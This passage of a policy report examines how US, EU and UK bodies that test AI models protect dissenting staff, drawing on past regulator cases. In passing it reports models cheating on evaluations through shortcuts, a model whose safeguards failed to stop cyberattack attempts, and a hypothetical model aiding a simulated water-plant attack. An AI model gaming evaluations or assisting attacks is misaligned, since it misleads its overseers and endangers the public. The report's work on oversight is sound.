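The security argument for secrecy is strongest for the details of a test. Testers ask a model to exploit real software weaknesses to find out whether it can help with a cyberattack, and they look for requests that get past its safeguards. A full record of that work would help an attacker. A foreign government might learn from even a summary which model is worth stealing, and Budd accepted in the letter that theft by adversaries was a serious risk. The *Journal* reported that the pause came as officials grew more worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

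However, the Kimi K3 assessment shows how much the centre can publish without giving attackers a method. It reports that the model scored 32 per cent on a test of 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The assessment also reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

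The one good reason to treat an American model differently is that a company that keeps its weights private can fix a safeguard if the government tells it about the weakness before publishing it. Moonshot was about to release the weights of Kimi K3, the files that let anyone run the model, and after that nobody could repair every copy. The chance of a repair justifies a delay while the company makes it, but it is a poor reason to withhold a summary indefinitely.

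The case for moving CAISI closer to the White House is that it had little influence from inside the Commerce Department. Commerce formally made the administration's 2026 decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI had apparently tested the model only days earlier, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. Yet Transformer found that the evaluations had little effect on the outcome, which senior officials and business leaders fought over among themselves. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce showed the need to bring CAISI's leadership closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

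Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, and a loan adds about $5 million in 2026. ABC News put the centre's allocation at roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer said the British institute had almost six times as much funding. The two comparisons are consistent if Transformer counted the loan, since both then imply a British budget of about $80 million to $90 million. Supporters of the new arrangement hope that more prominence will bring more funding. A House bill would raise the centre's budget to $20 million and write its role into law, and a broader draft bill would authorise $100 million.

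Testers who report to the White House may be heard sooner, but one of the people hearing them would be Cairncross, who helped stop them from publishing. An informal arrangement may also leave no record of who asked for a change. After the FDA monitored its device reviewers, officials could not agree on who had authorised the monitoring, even though the FDA is a single agency with a formal chain of command.

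### A tester's position under US law

Suppose a CAISI tester concludes that a model could help an untrained person carry out a serious attack, and managers transfer the tester for standing by that conclusion. The warning could count as a report of a "substantial and specific danger" under the Whistleblower Protection Act, but the danger comes from a private company's product. The Merit Systems Protection Board has protected disclosures about outside bodies that an agency oversees, but CAISI's dealings with developers are voluntary, so the argument for protection is weaker for an AI tester than for a bank examiner.

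It would help if the tester's report also described wrongdoing by the government itself, such as hiding a result from officials who were about to rely on it. The tester might have trouble naming a rule that managers had broken, because a voluntary framework is not a law or regulation, and this one isn't public. Carmen Segarra lost her case because the letter that Goldman Sachs had failed to follow was only guidance.

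Protection also depends on where staff work. The Act excludes the NSA, which has a leading part in the new classified testing, so an analyst doing the same work there would have to use the separate, weaker rules for intelligence staff. Employees on loan from Commerce to the White House would probably keep their rights, but it is less clear whether someone who took a new post there would. It isn't known whether any CAISI post falls under Schedule Policy/Career.

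### The EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute

The European Union and the United Kingdom have comparable bodies with different legal foundations. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces rules. The UK's AI Security Institute is a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

| | CAISSI | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
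| Legal basis | Commerce Department decision, with no statute that defines its role | Commission decision of 2024 and the EU AI Act | No statute of its own |
| Access to models | Voluntary | The Commission can compel it | Voluntary |
| Who can remove the head | Commerce, and in practice the White House | The Commission | The department, under civil service rules |
| Staff whistleblower rules | Whistleblower Protection Act | EU Staff Regulations | Employment Rights Act 1996 |
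| Who decides what to publish | NIST, subject to White House instructions | The Commission | The institute and its department |
| Dissent channel for technical findings | None publicly known | None specific to AI, but staff can question an order in writing | None specific to AI, but staff can complain under the Civil Service Code |

From August 2026, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model, test the model and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions can't withdraw from testing, as it could in the United States or Britain. The evaluator can also cite a binding rule that the company has broken.

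The office is less independent of its own superiors. Its head is a Commission official, whom the Commission can move to another post or retire early "in the interests of the service". The head could challenge that decision in the EU courts, but has no fixed term like those that protect the leaders of many independent regulators. A Commission that wanted better relations with American companies or the US government could replace the head and present it as a routine change.

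The EU's Staff Regulations require employees to report possible illegal activity that harms the EU's interests, or serious breaches of an official's duties. They forbid punishing anyone who does so reasonably and honestly. Employees can report to their superiors or to OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. If they get no adequate response within a reasonable time, they can turn to a few other bodies, including the European Parliament and the European Ombudsman. These provisions don't cover disclosures to the press and have no separate category for dangers to the public. An engineer who thinks managers have underestimated the risk of a lawful product would therefore struggle to use them.

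A less well-known EU rule may be more useful. An official who considers an order irregular, or likely to cause serious difficulties, must tell the superior who gave it and can ask for the order in writing. If the superior's answer is inadequate, the official can take the question one level higher. The official must normally obey if the order is confirmed, but the regulations forbid punishing anyone for raising the objection. Segarra had no such protection when Michael Silva asked her to change her finding. Under the EU rule, she could at least have required the instruction in writing.

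The rules also cover staff on temporary contracts, but managers can decline to renew a contract without dismissing anyone. Two of the monitored FDA device reviewers lost their posts in much the same way. Staff who want to publish something about the EU's work must notify the Commission, which has 30 working days to object on the ground that publication could seriously harm the EU's interests. Even if it doesn't object, they can't reveal confidential information from a company's files.

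Britain's institute depends more heavily on the government of the day. Ministers could merge it, close it or give it a new purpose without asking Parliament, and in 2025 they renamed what was then the AI Safety Institute. Its head is a civil servant covered by ordinary employment law, so a minister cannot simply dismiss that person as a US president can dismiss a political appointee. But the department can reassign its officials. In September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as interim director.

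British law suits technical warnings better than the EU rules do. The Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended by a 1998 whistleblowing law, protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered. An appeal tribunal has held that the wrongdoing need not be the employer's own, so British staff who report problems at private companies avoid much of the uncertainty their American counterparts face. The main limit for AI testers is that a disclosure loses its protection if making it is a crime, and the Official Secrets Act can make it a crime to reveal damaging information about security or defence.

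Civil servants can also complain to the independent Civil Service Commission if someone asks them to breach the Civil Service Code, under which they must not "ignore inconvenient facts" when they give advice. An evaluator whose manager ordered them to remove a bad result could probably use this route. It would help little in an honest disagreement over what the result meant, because neither side would be breaching the code.

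The British institute has no legal powers, but it seems to have had more influence than CAISSI. Transformer noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by the institute and none found by CAISSI. The institute also has more than three times as many staff, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. This gives some support to the view that testers benefit from being close to political leaders. That closeness hasn't stopped some of the institute's findings from reaching the public through the companies' documents and its joint work with CAISSI. A British tester who disagreed with the prime minister's adviser might still find it hard to take the disagreement further.

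### The EU scientific panel's alerts

The AI Act created a panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for "systemic risk", a category with stricter duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add other models because of their abilities or reach.

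An alert must identify a contact at the company and set out the facts and reasons behind the suspicion. The AI Office must then inform a board of representatives from the member states before the Commission uses its powers to investigate. The Commission can demand documents, test the model and, if it finds a serious risk, require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Under the Act, the Commission "may" use these powers after an alert, but it doesn't have to.

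This gives a technical concern a second route outside the control of the office's managers. If they dismissed an evaluator's warning and the panel independently reached the same conclusion, the managers would face a written, reasoned alert from outside experts. But an employee cannot make the panel act, and could breach confidentiality by giving it material it had no authority to see. The Commission also chooses the panel's members, which could matter if it came to see some of them as troublesome.

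Neither the panel nor the Commission appears to have announced an alert by early December 2026. The panel may not have used the power, but the Act does not require anyone to publish an alert. The Commission had been able to enforce the rules for only four months by then, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence about whether the power works.

### Laws for AI company employees

Several laws and bills protect people who work for AI companies, but they do not cover the public officials who test those companies' models. California's SB 53 (2025) forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers. A safety warning is protected only if the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) criticise this threshold as too high in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower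 Protection Right On Its First Try*. SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken the law's transparency requirements.

SB 53 places its duties on developers as employers, so it doesn't protect a CAISI tester from retaliation by the Commerce Department, where the tester works. California could not solve this by widening the law's definition of an employee, because a state generally can't regulate how the federal government treats its staff. SB 53 protects a company researcher who takes a warning to a federal authority, but an official who receives the warning and passes it to an unwilling manager has to rely on federal law for protection.

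Senator Charles Grassley, who had defended David Graham at the FDA, introduced a federal bill for AI company employees in May 2025. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger", the standard the Whistleblower Protection Act already applies to government staff. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which also covered contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Government staff who test AI models currently have better protection when reporting such dangers than the people who build the models. Sayidali and colleagues note that the Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and that most state laws protect private workers only if they report a breach of the law.

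Staff at public bodies and staff at AI companies need different rules, partly because their employers have different ways of silencing them. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. A government agency has no equity to withhold, but it can classify a report, reassign its author or let an appointment expire.

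Better protection for company employees would still help public testers indirectly. Testers who depend on a company for access see mostly what it chooses to show them. If employees can safely report hidden test results, testers have another source of evidence, and it is harder for a manager to dismiss a tester's concern as speculation.

### What makes dissent difficult in AI testing

When companies control access to their models, managers at the testing bodies have a reason to discourage criticism even if no company asks them to. If a harsh report persuades a developer to leave a voluntary agreement, the whole team loses pre-release access to that developer's next model. The FDA doesn't face quite the same risk, because a drug company can't sell a new drug without its approval. Access also affects the quality of the evidence. Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the American and British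 testers could run only some of their cyber tests, and they estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark.

Test results can support more than one reasonable reading. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. With one success in ten, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If a manager played down the danger by saying that the model rarely succeeded, a tester who had only those ten attempts would find it difficult to show that this reading was unreasonable, which is roughly what a claim of gross mismanagement requires. Other results were clearer. In the browser test, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the most capable models managed it in about 20 of 41 tasks.

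Models can also cheat on evaluations, a problem CAISI has discussed on its research blog. Because a high score may reflect a shortcut instead of real ability, a manager can raise a legitimate technical objection to almost any alarming result, even if the manager's real reason is dislike of the result.

Confidentiality limits whom a dissenting tester can ask for help. The tester may be unable to show the evidence to an outside lawyer or a second expert without permission from the managers who rejected it. An engineer who doubts a reactor analysis can often consult published research on similar reactors, but a tester may be one of very few people outside a company who have used an unreleased model. Trade secrets caused a similar problem for the FDA's device reviewers. When testing is classified, unauthorized disclosure can also bring criminal penalties and the loss of a security clearance.

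The timetable is also short. The June order allows companies to provide access up to 30 days before release, after an earlier draft reportedly proposed 90. That is about 21 working days, the longest the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now aims to spend on a differing professional opinion. If a tester found a problem halfway through, even the commission's fastest procedure, at 11 working days, would barely finish before the model's release. Testing can take most of the 30 days. The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared 31 days after that model's release, and the preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 appeared seven days after its release.

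Few people have the skills for this work, and many of them move between government and the companies. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. An agency that refused to hire such people would lose much of the expertise it needs to check the companies' claims. But a tester who hopes to return to a company has a reason to avoid offending it, as David Beim argued about bank examiners, especially when there are few other possible employers. In a field this small, a colleague or company could often guess who had written an anonymous objection.

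The same job market can also make dissent easier. A skilled tester who loses a government post can probably find a better-paid one quickly, unlike an FAA inspector or a drug reviewer whose expertise is mainly useful to one agency. The tester may therefore be more willing to resign than to fight a retaliation claim for five years. Resigning protects the tester's income, but the agency loses an expert, and if the reason for leaving stays confidential, the public never learns of the disagreement.

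## What protects dissenting staff: the evidence on each design

Nobody has publicly documented retaliation against an AI tester at a public body, so lessons on how to protect these testers have to come from older regulators. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Technical question | Retaliation or pressure | Strength of proof | Was the dissenter right? | Effect on oversight | Who corrected it |
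|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed, Segarra | Did Goldman have a firm-wide conflicts policy? | Request to change the finding, then dismissal | Pressure on tape; motive for dismissal never tried | Probably, under the guidance she had to apply | The Fed rejected the finding | Nobody |
| SEC, Stanford examiners | Was the bank a Ponzi scheme? | Enforcement ignored referrals | Strong on inaction; no punishment over Stanford | Yes | More than 11 years' delay | New managers, then the SEC after Madoff |
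| SEC, Preuitt | Were half-day examinations useful? | Reprimand and transfer | Inspector general reportedly found retaliation | Headquarters stopped the plan | Two of three supervisors lost | Nobody, as of 2011 |
| FDA, Graham | Did Vioxx cause heart attacks? | Pressure on wording, slow clearance | Emails show the pressure; smear calls disputed | Yes on the risk, unclear on the toll | Late publication | Merck, after its own trial |
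| FDA, Mosholder | Did antidepressants make children suicidal? | Cancelled presentation | Strong | Yes | Warning came eight months later | The FDA, after a reanalysis |
| FDA device reviewers | Did imaging devices need more evidence? | Monitoring; four of five lost their posts | Monitoring certain, motive disputed | Partly | Loss of critics; otherwise unknown | The FDA changed its monitoring rules |
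| FCC engineers | How far do power-line signals spread? | Blacked-out conclusions | Conclusive; no punishment alleged | Partly | Public could not answer the evidence | A federal appeals court |
| FCC, Shiman | Would single channels cost less? | Conclusion dictated by email | Strong | Unsettled | Unreliable report | A House committee exposed it |
| NRC, Peck | Did a reactor meet its earthquake limit? | Alleged harassment and investigations | Weak | Unsettled | Full answer, same decision | Nobody |
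| Veterans Affairs fellow | Did an AI tool speed up claims? | Early end to contract | Suggestive, not yet tried | Largely | Faulty tool went back into use | The department withdrew it |
| FDA tobacco toxicologist | How should reviewers assess harmful ingredients? | Obstructed objection | Strong; no finding of retaliation | Largely | Weak method in use | The OSC and outside experts |

In most of these cases, the evidence of pressure to change a finding is stronger than the evidence that managers punished its author. A manager who wants different wording has to ask someone for it, and the request survives in an email or on a tape, but few managers write down their real reasons for dismissing someone.

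None of the dissenters got a technical decision changed by winning an employment claim. The corrections came mostly from people with no stake in the original decision, such as judges, outside scientists or new managers.

The managers' reasons varied. Those in Fort Worth wanted cases they could count, those at the New York Fed wanted consensus, and Kevin Martin's office at the FCC wanted a particular policy. A different way of counting cases might have helped Stanford's depositors, but a stronger whistleblower law would have done little for them. The table probably makes dissenters look more reliable than they are, because journalists and Congress rarely revisit warnings that turned out to be wrong.

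### Legal remedies after the fact

Retaliation law repairs the employee's career and is supposed to deter managers from retaliating. Official success rates are low. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC)'s *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* covers all "prohibited personnel practices", which include retaliation and other abuses such as nepotism. The OSC usually reaches a favourable outcome by negotiating a remedy with the agency, such as a payment or a new post.

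| Fiscal year | Complaints closed | Cases with a favourable outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,390 | 295 | 12% |
| 2022 | 2,382 | 310 | 13% |
| 2023 | 2,879 | 289 | 10% |
| 2024 | 3,768 | 318 | 8% |
| 2025 | 6,210 | 295 | 5% |

The number of successes barely changed while closed complaints rose by 160 per cent. The mass dismissals of 2025 explain part of this. The OSC rejected about 2,000 complaints from fired probationary workers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fired probationary workers have their complaints dropped by investigating agency*. Without those complaints, the 2025 success rate would be about 7 per cent. The OSC has only about 123 staff and may be unable to negotiate many more than 300 cases a year. It rarely litigates, and it petitioned the Merit Systems Protection Board for corrective action once in those five years.

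Employees who go on to the Board do worse. According to MSPB's *Annual Performance Report for FY 2025* (2026), its judges ruled on the merits of 175 appeals that included a claim of reprisal for whistleblowing, and found reprisal in six. In 74 others, they held that the agency would have taken the same action anyway. Agencies therefore won 74 of the 80 cases in which the employee had shown that a disclosure contributed to the action, even though they had to meet a standard of proof that Congress meant to be difficult.

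The 3 per cent figure underestimates how many claimants get something. Of the 605 appeals that employees brought after going to the OSC, 108 ended in settlement, and agencies have good reason to settle the cases they expect to lose. An employee can also lose the reprisal claim but overturn a dismissal on other grounds. Nobody knows how many of the losing claims were true.

Delay weakens the remedy further. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Merit Systems Protection Board 101* advises many employees to expect an initial decision to take six months to a year or more. Either side can then ask the Board's two members to review that decision, but one of them, Henry Kerner, used to run the OSC and often stands aside from cases involving it. He had recused himself more than 100 times by April 2026, according to FedSmith's *What Federal Employees Need to Know as MSPB Recusals Undermine Review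 Process* (2026).

FBI staff have long had to rely mainly on an in-house remedy, much like the one now left to employees in Schedule Policy/Career. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2024) examined all 50 complaints that Justice Department adjudicators closed between 2018 and 2022. Twenty-four failed to meet the basic requirements, eight ended in settlement and four led to an order for corrective action. The longest took about six and a half years. Four in 50 looks better than the Board's record, but the two are not directly comparable, because the FBI complaints could include ones that investigators had already endorsed, while the Board's 605 appeals were ones in which the OSC had not sought corrective action.

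### Dissent channels at six agencies

A dissent channel lets staff object without first having to suffer punishment. In *Stifling Dissent*, a report for the watchdog group POGO, Van Schooten and Schwellenbach (2020) compared the channels at six agencies. They used agency and court records and interviews with former officials, not a representative sample of staff.

| Agency | Who could file | Time for an answer | Appeal | Known use |
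|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | Direct employees | Usually 60 days | No | 5 to 10 a year in most periods |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Employees; contractors in one procedure | 120-day goal in one procedure, since shortened | In one procedure | About 18 a year across both, 2010–2018 |
| Agency for International Development | Employees and contractors | 30 days | No | A handful a year at most |
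| Energy Department | Employees and contractors | 80 days | Yes | No public figures |
| NASA | Direct employees | No deadline | Yes, up to the agency's head | No central count |
| FDA drug centre | Direct employees | About 52 days | On procedure only | Two in nine years |

The State Department's channel only ensures that senior officials hear an objection, while the technical agencies' channels are meant to resolve it, which takes longer but is more likely to lead to a change. In 2019, for example, an employee's appeal over reactor fuel led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to clarify its policies. POGO found few other public successes, but there could be more because most agencies publish so little about their cases.

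The FDA's drug centre has had a panel procedure for disputes since 2004, the year of the Vioxx hearing. The centre had more than 5,000 employees, but in nine years they filed two objections. Neither reached a panel, because the ombudsman decided that they didn't meet the criteria. A panel could consider only disputes with serious consequences for public health. That threshold keeps out trivial complaints, but it also requires a scientist to prove much of the case before a panel reviews it.

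Low use of a formal channel is hard to interpret because it can have different causes, even within one agency. Some former officials told POGO that staff felt able to object informally. A former deputy head of the development agency remembered only one formal filing in his time, but said more people wrote directly to his office after he announced the channel. Other employees thought filing was pointless or dangerous.

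NASA's separate safety reporting system offers some evidence that anonymity helps. Staff and contractors mail a report to an outside company, which removes their names before passing it on. The system received at least 808 reports in 33 years, or about 25 a year. It works better for reporting a cracked part than for disputing an analysis, because a reviewer often has to question the analyst, and in a small team colleagues can tell who wrote a report from its subject.

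Whistleblower law may not protect employees who use the channels. The OSC told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that the question was "untested." If an employee's objection counts only as a policy disagreement, their only protection may be the agency's promise not to retaliate.

### Publication, separate offices and outside experts

Publishing staff findings protects the evidence more than the staff who produced it. It protects drafts least. A manager can still overrule a reviewer, but outsiders can see it, as happened with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab.

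The FDA has published drug reviews under the 2007 act while keeping many device disputes secret. A researcher could compare how managers in the drug and device centres treated dissent before and after the act, but no such study appears to exist. The comparison would be imperfect because drugs and devices face different standards of evidence.

A separate safety office gives the dissenter a boss who did not approve the product. David Graham worked in one at the FDA, but in 2006 GAO found that the office had no independent power to make decisions and that the FDA had excluded its staff from some meetings with outside advisers. The examiners in the SEC's Fort Worth office were also separate from the lawyers who could have sued Stanford. In both cases, staff could raise a warning, but another office could ignore it. A separate safety office would work better if it could act alone in an emergency,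 or at least demand a written answer to its warnings.

Outside panels are useful when the dispute is about evidence and the panel can see all of it. They rightly sided with the tobacco toxicologist, and they supported the managers on CT colonography screening. They rarely make the final decision. Audrey Zhang and colleagues (2019) studied FDA advisory committee votes from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency departed from about 22 per cent of them. The FDA was stricter than its advisers in about three-quarters of those disagreements, so an outside panel isn't always more cautious than the agency.

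The Energy Department has a sensible compromise. Its panels only advise, but managers need a senior official's approval to depart from their recommendations.

### Inspectors general, the OSC and Congress

Outside investigators can obtain documents that a dissenter cannot, and they are the source of much of what is known about the Stanford and FCC cases. They are slower to fix the problem.

The OSC rarely uses its power to make agency heads investigate a warning. In fiscal 2025 it received 2,535 disclosures and referred 23. Agencies confirmed at least part of the allegations in about two-thirds of the investigations with a recorded result from 2022 to 2025 (153 of 233). The OSC seems to refer mostly well-founded warnings, though there is no way to tell how many well-founded ones it doesn't refer.

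In one case, employees of the Mine Safety and Health Administration revealed that the agency had listed active mines in US Pacific territories as "abandoned", which let it avoid inspections the law required. The investigation confirmed this, and the Labor Department's inspector general issued an urgent alert about miners' safety.

A confirmed warning does not always lead to a remedy. Gabe Bruno managed the FAA office that oversaw AirTran, the airline in Kim Farrington's case. He designed a programme to retest mechanics whose certificates came from an examiner later convicted of fraud, and 75 per cent of those retested failed. The FAA cancelled the programme with more than 1,000 mechanics still to test. Devine, Devine and colleagues say in *Whistleblower Witch Hunts* (2010) that the OSC twice rejected the FAA's reports on Bruno's disclosures as inadequate, but no significant correction followed.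 They wrote for a whistleblower defence group and chose 12 cases to illustrate a problem, so these cases can't show how common the problem is.

Inspectors general can also be a threat to dissenting staff. Lawrence Criscione, an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, believed the agency was ignoring the danger that an upstream dam failure posed to a reactor. In 2012 he sent an unclassified report to congressional offices. The commission's inspector general referred him to the Justice Department for alleged computer fraud, according to Van Schooten and Schwellenbach. The prosecutor declined the case, and Criscione kept his job.

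The investigators' own jobs are less secure than they were. President Trump dismissed at least 17 inspectors general in January 2025, according to POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*. Congress can still hold hearings and demand documents, but it usually acts on a few prominent cases, often after the harm is done.

### Secure employment

Job security protects staff before any retaliation happens, because a manager who needs evidence to dismiss someone has less to threaten them with. GAO's *Whistleblowers* (May 2020) compared permanent employees with those still on probation, whom agencies can dismiss much more easily. About 14,000 employees filed disclosures or retaliation complaints with the OSC from 2014 to 2018, according to Government Executive (2020).

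| Dismissal rate, fiscal 2018 | All employees in the group | Those who filed (lowest estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| Probationary | 1.1% | 10.1% |

On GAO's lowest estimates, permanent and probationary staff who filed with the OSC were both dismissed at nine or ten times the normal rate for their group. Because the normal rate was lower for permanent staff, a far smaller share of those who filed lost their jobs. The estimates for probationary staff are very uncertain because the OSC did not ask people whether they were on probation. The true dismissal rate for probationary staff who filed could have been as high as 47 per cent.

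These figures do not show that filing caused the dismissals. Some employees file because they expect to be dismissed, and others file after they have been. Nextgov's *Quick Hits* (2020) reports that Kerner, then the Special Counsel, objected that better data would not settle the question because agencies dismiss probationers more often anyway. He was right that probationers are dismissed more often, but that does not explain why employees who filed were dismissed so much more often than others in the same group.

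Protections for probationary employees have since weakened. GAO reported that in 2025 agencies gained the power to consider whether keeping these employees would advance organisational goals. According to Legis1, a new rule on their appeals took effect on 2 September 2026 and left them with very limited recourse. They can still take a retaliation complaint to the OSC. A newly hired AI tester would probably be on probation, however senior in the field.

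### Does protection increase reporting?

Congress first protected federal whistleblowers in 1978. In a 1983 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), 53 per cent of employees who had kept quiet about misconduct said they did so because they thought nothing would be done about it. This was the most common reason, according to GAO, and protection from punishment does not address it. MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) found that, among employees who did report misconduct, the share doing so anonymously rose from about 24 per cent in 1980 to 41 per cent in 1983.

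After Congress strengthened the law in 1989, the Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed more than 13,000 employees. It found some progress on reporting, but a larger share of employees who had made disclosures said they had suffered reprisal. Marcia Miceli and colleagues (1999) compared the surveys from 1980 to 1992 and reached a similar conclusion. The rise in retaliation suggests that the law did not deter managers very much, but it does not prove that the law failed, because more reporting gives managers more people to punish.

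The share of employees who perceived reprisal for whistleblowing rose from 8.1 per cent in 2010 to 14.3 per cent in 2016, although Congress had strengthened the law again in 2012, according to the Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing Number of Federal Employees Report an Increase in Discrimination*. The share who had seen any prohibited personnel practice fell from 46 per cent in 2016 to 29 per cent in 2021. MSPB's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* notes that the two practices involving partisan politics had nonetheless doubled since 2010.

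Modesitt (2021), in *The War on Whistleblowers*, suggests that confidence in the OSC's leaders affects how many people make disclosures to the office. Disclosures rose from 435 in 2006 to 1,965 in 2015, as a respected Special Counsel replaced a discredited one, and fell to 1,373 by 2019. This pattern fits her theory, but the record high of 2,535 in 2025 does not, because the President had just dismissed the Special Counsel. Mass dismissals that year gave many more people a reason to complain.

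Surveys of scientists cover pressure on findings more directly. In 2002 the health department's inspector general surveyed FDA drug reviewers, and about 400 replied, just under half of those asked. Eighteen per cent said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite their reservations. In 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists sent questionnaires to 5,918 FDA scientists and received 997 replies (17 per cent). About 18 per cent of respondents said that someone had asked them, for non-scientific reasons, to alter or leave out technical information or conclusions. If none of the scientists who didn't reply had ever had such a request, the true share would be about 3 per cent, or roughly 180 scientists.

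Audits of scientific integrity policies show that formal complaints reveal little. In 2022 GAO examined four health agencies, including the FDA, and found no formal internal reports of political interference with science from 2010 to 2021. Yet some employees told the auditors they had seen what they considered interference and not reported it, in some cases for fear of retaliation. At the Environmental Protection Agency, 4,320 employees (23.5 per cent) answered an inspector general's survey published in 2020. Of those with a basis to judge, 56 per cent were satisfied with how the agency carried out its scientific integrity policy, but 59 per cent were dissatisfied with its culture of scientific integrity.

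### What protection costs

Every objection takes time, and a delayed approval can hurt people too. A boy with a fatal muscle disease may die before a two-year dispute ends. NASA normally puts a disputed decision on hold, but a manager can proceed by formally accepting responsibility for the risk. This also makes clear who is in charge, which appeals and panels can leave uncertain. Otherwise, if a decision goes wrong, the manager can blame the panel and the panel can say it only gave advice.

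More protection probably also brings more unfounded claims. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider (2020) tested this in a laboratory experiment with participants playing employers, employees and prosecutors. When employees could obtain protection by claiming to believe in wrongdoing, they made more true reports and more false ones. The false reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened the deterrent against wrongdoing. A stricter test based on facts reduced the problem. The players had no careers at stake, and American law requires a reasonable belief, not just a claimed one. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the risks of badly designed protection than of how often federal employees make false reports.

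Openness also has drawbacks. Reviewers who expect publication may write more cautiously, and companies may share less if they fear leaks. But secrecy does not reliably prevent leaks. The FDA's device reviewers went to Congress after objecting inside the agency, and someone then gave documents to the press. A channel through which staff get a prompt and serious answer may prevent some leaks, because it gives them less reason to go outside the agency.

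### Why no study isolates one design

Agencies tend to adopt these protections after a disaster, when they are also changing leaders, budgets and rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission created its first channel after Three Mile Island, and NASA added protections after each of its two space shuttle losses. If safety then improves, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the channel. Some of it might have happened anyway, since the years after a disaster are usually safer than the year of the disaster.

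The outcomes are hard to count as well. More complaints could mean more retaliation or more trust in the complaints office. Complaint counts miss findings that managers quietly softened, and the disasters that dissenters prevented don't appear in any record. Even a good count would cover few cases, because formal scientific objections are rare.

An auditor could detect softened findings, whether or not anyone complained, by comparing a random sample of staff drafts with the final versions and asking the staff who wrote them about the differences. To test a new dissent channel, an agency could introduce it in some offices a year before others and run the same audit in both groups. None of the evidence described here comes from a test like that.

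### An AI evaluator with six days to spare

Suppose Okoye, an evaluator still on probation, works at a US government body that tests AI models. Six days before a company releases a new model, Okoye finds that the model guided an untrained volunteer through a complete attack on a simulated water plant in 7 of 20 trials. The true rate is probably between 15 and 59 per cent, so chance alone does not explain the result. Okoye's manager deletes the finding from the report for the company and senior officials. The manager says that the simulator's manual may have been in the model's training data, so the result might not apply to a real plant.

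The objection could be correct, which is what makes the case difficult. The designs would help in different ways.

| Design | Before the release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Legal remedy | Nothing; deleting a paragraph is not a personnel action | Could reinstate Okoye after a retaliatory dismissal, probably months later |
| Dissent channel | Could attach Okoye's objection to the report; a full review would finish too late | Leaves a written answer |
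| Publication | Little, because the manager changed a draft | Could expose the deletion if drafts and test logs are public |
| Separate safety office | Could warn the company itself, if it has that power | Keeps its own record |
| Outside experts | Could repeat the trials on an unfamiliar plant, if they already have clearance and access | Advise on better tests |
| OSC, inspector general or Congress | Can receive the warning at once but cannot stop the release | Can investigate and obtain documents |
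| Secure employment | Would make it safer for Okoye to object | Makes dismissal harder |

The OSC accepts disclosures about the censorship of technical information, which fits this case well. But it has 45 days to decide whether to refer a disclosure, and the agency then normally has 60 more to report back. Okoye would also have to avoid sharing classified or proprietary details with anyone not authorized to see them. If she called a congressional committee, it might quickly question the agency's head, though few new employees would risk that call over a result their manager had challenged on technical grounds.

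The most useful rule for those six days would let the manager disagree with Okoye's finding but not delete it, and would send both views to the company and the officials the same day. Two outside experts, approved before testing began, could then change the simulated plant and repeat the 20 trials. If the model still succeeded about as often, the manager's explanation would look weak. If it failed every time, Okoye's warning would need rewriting, and the company would learn that before the release.
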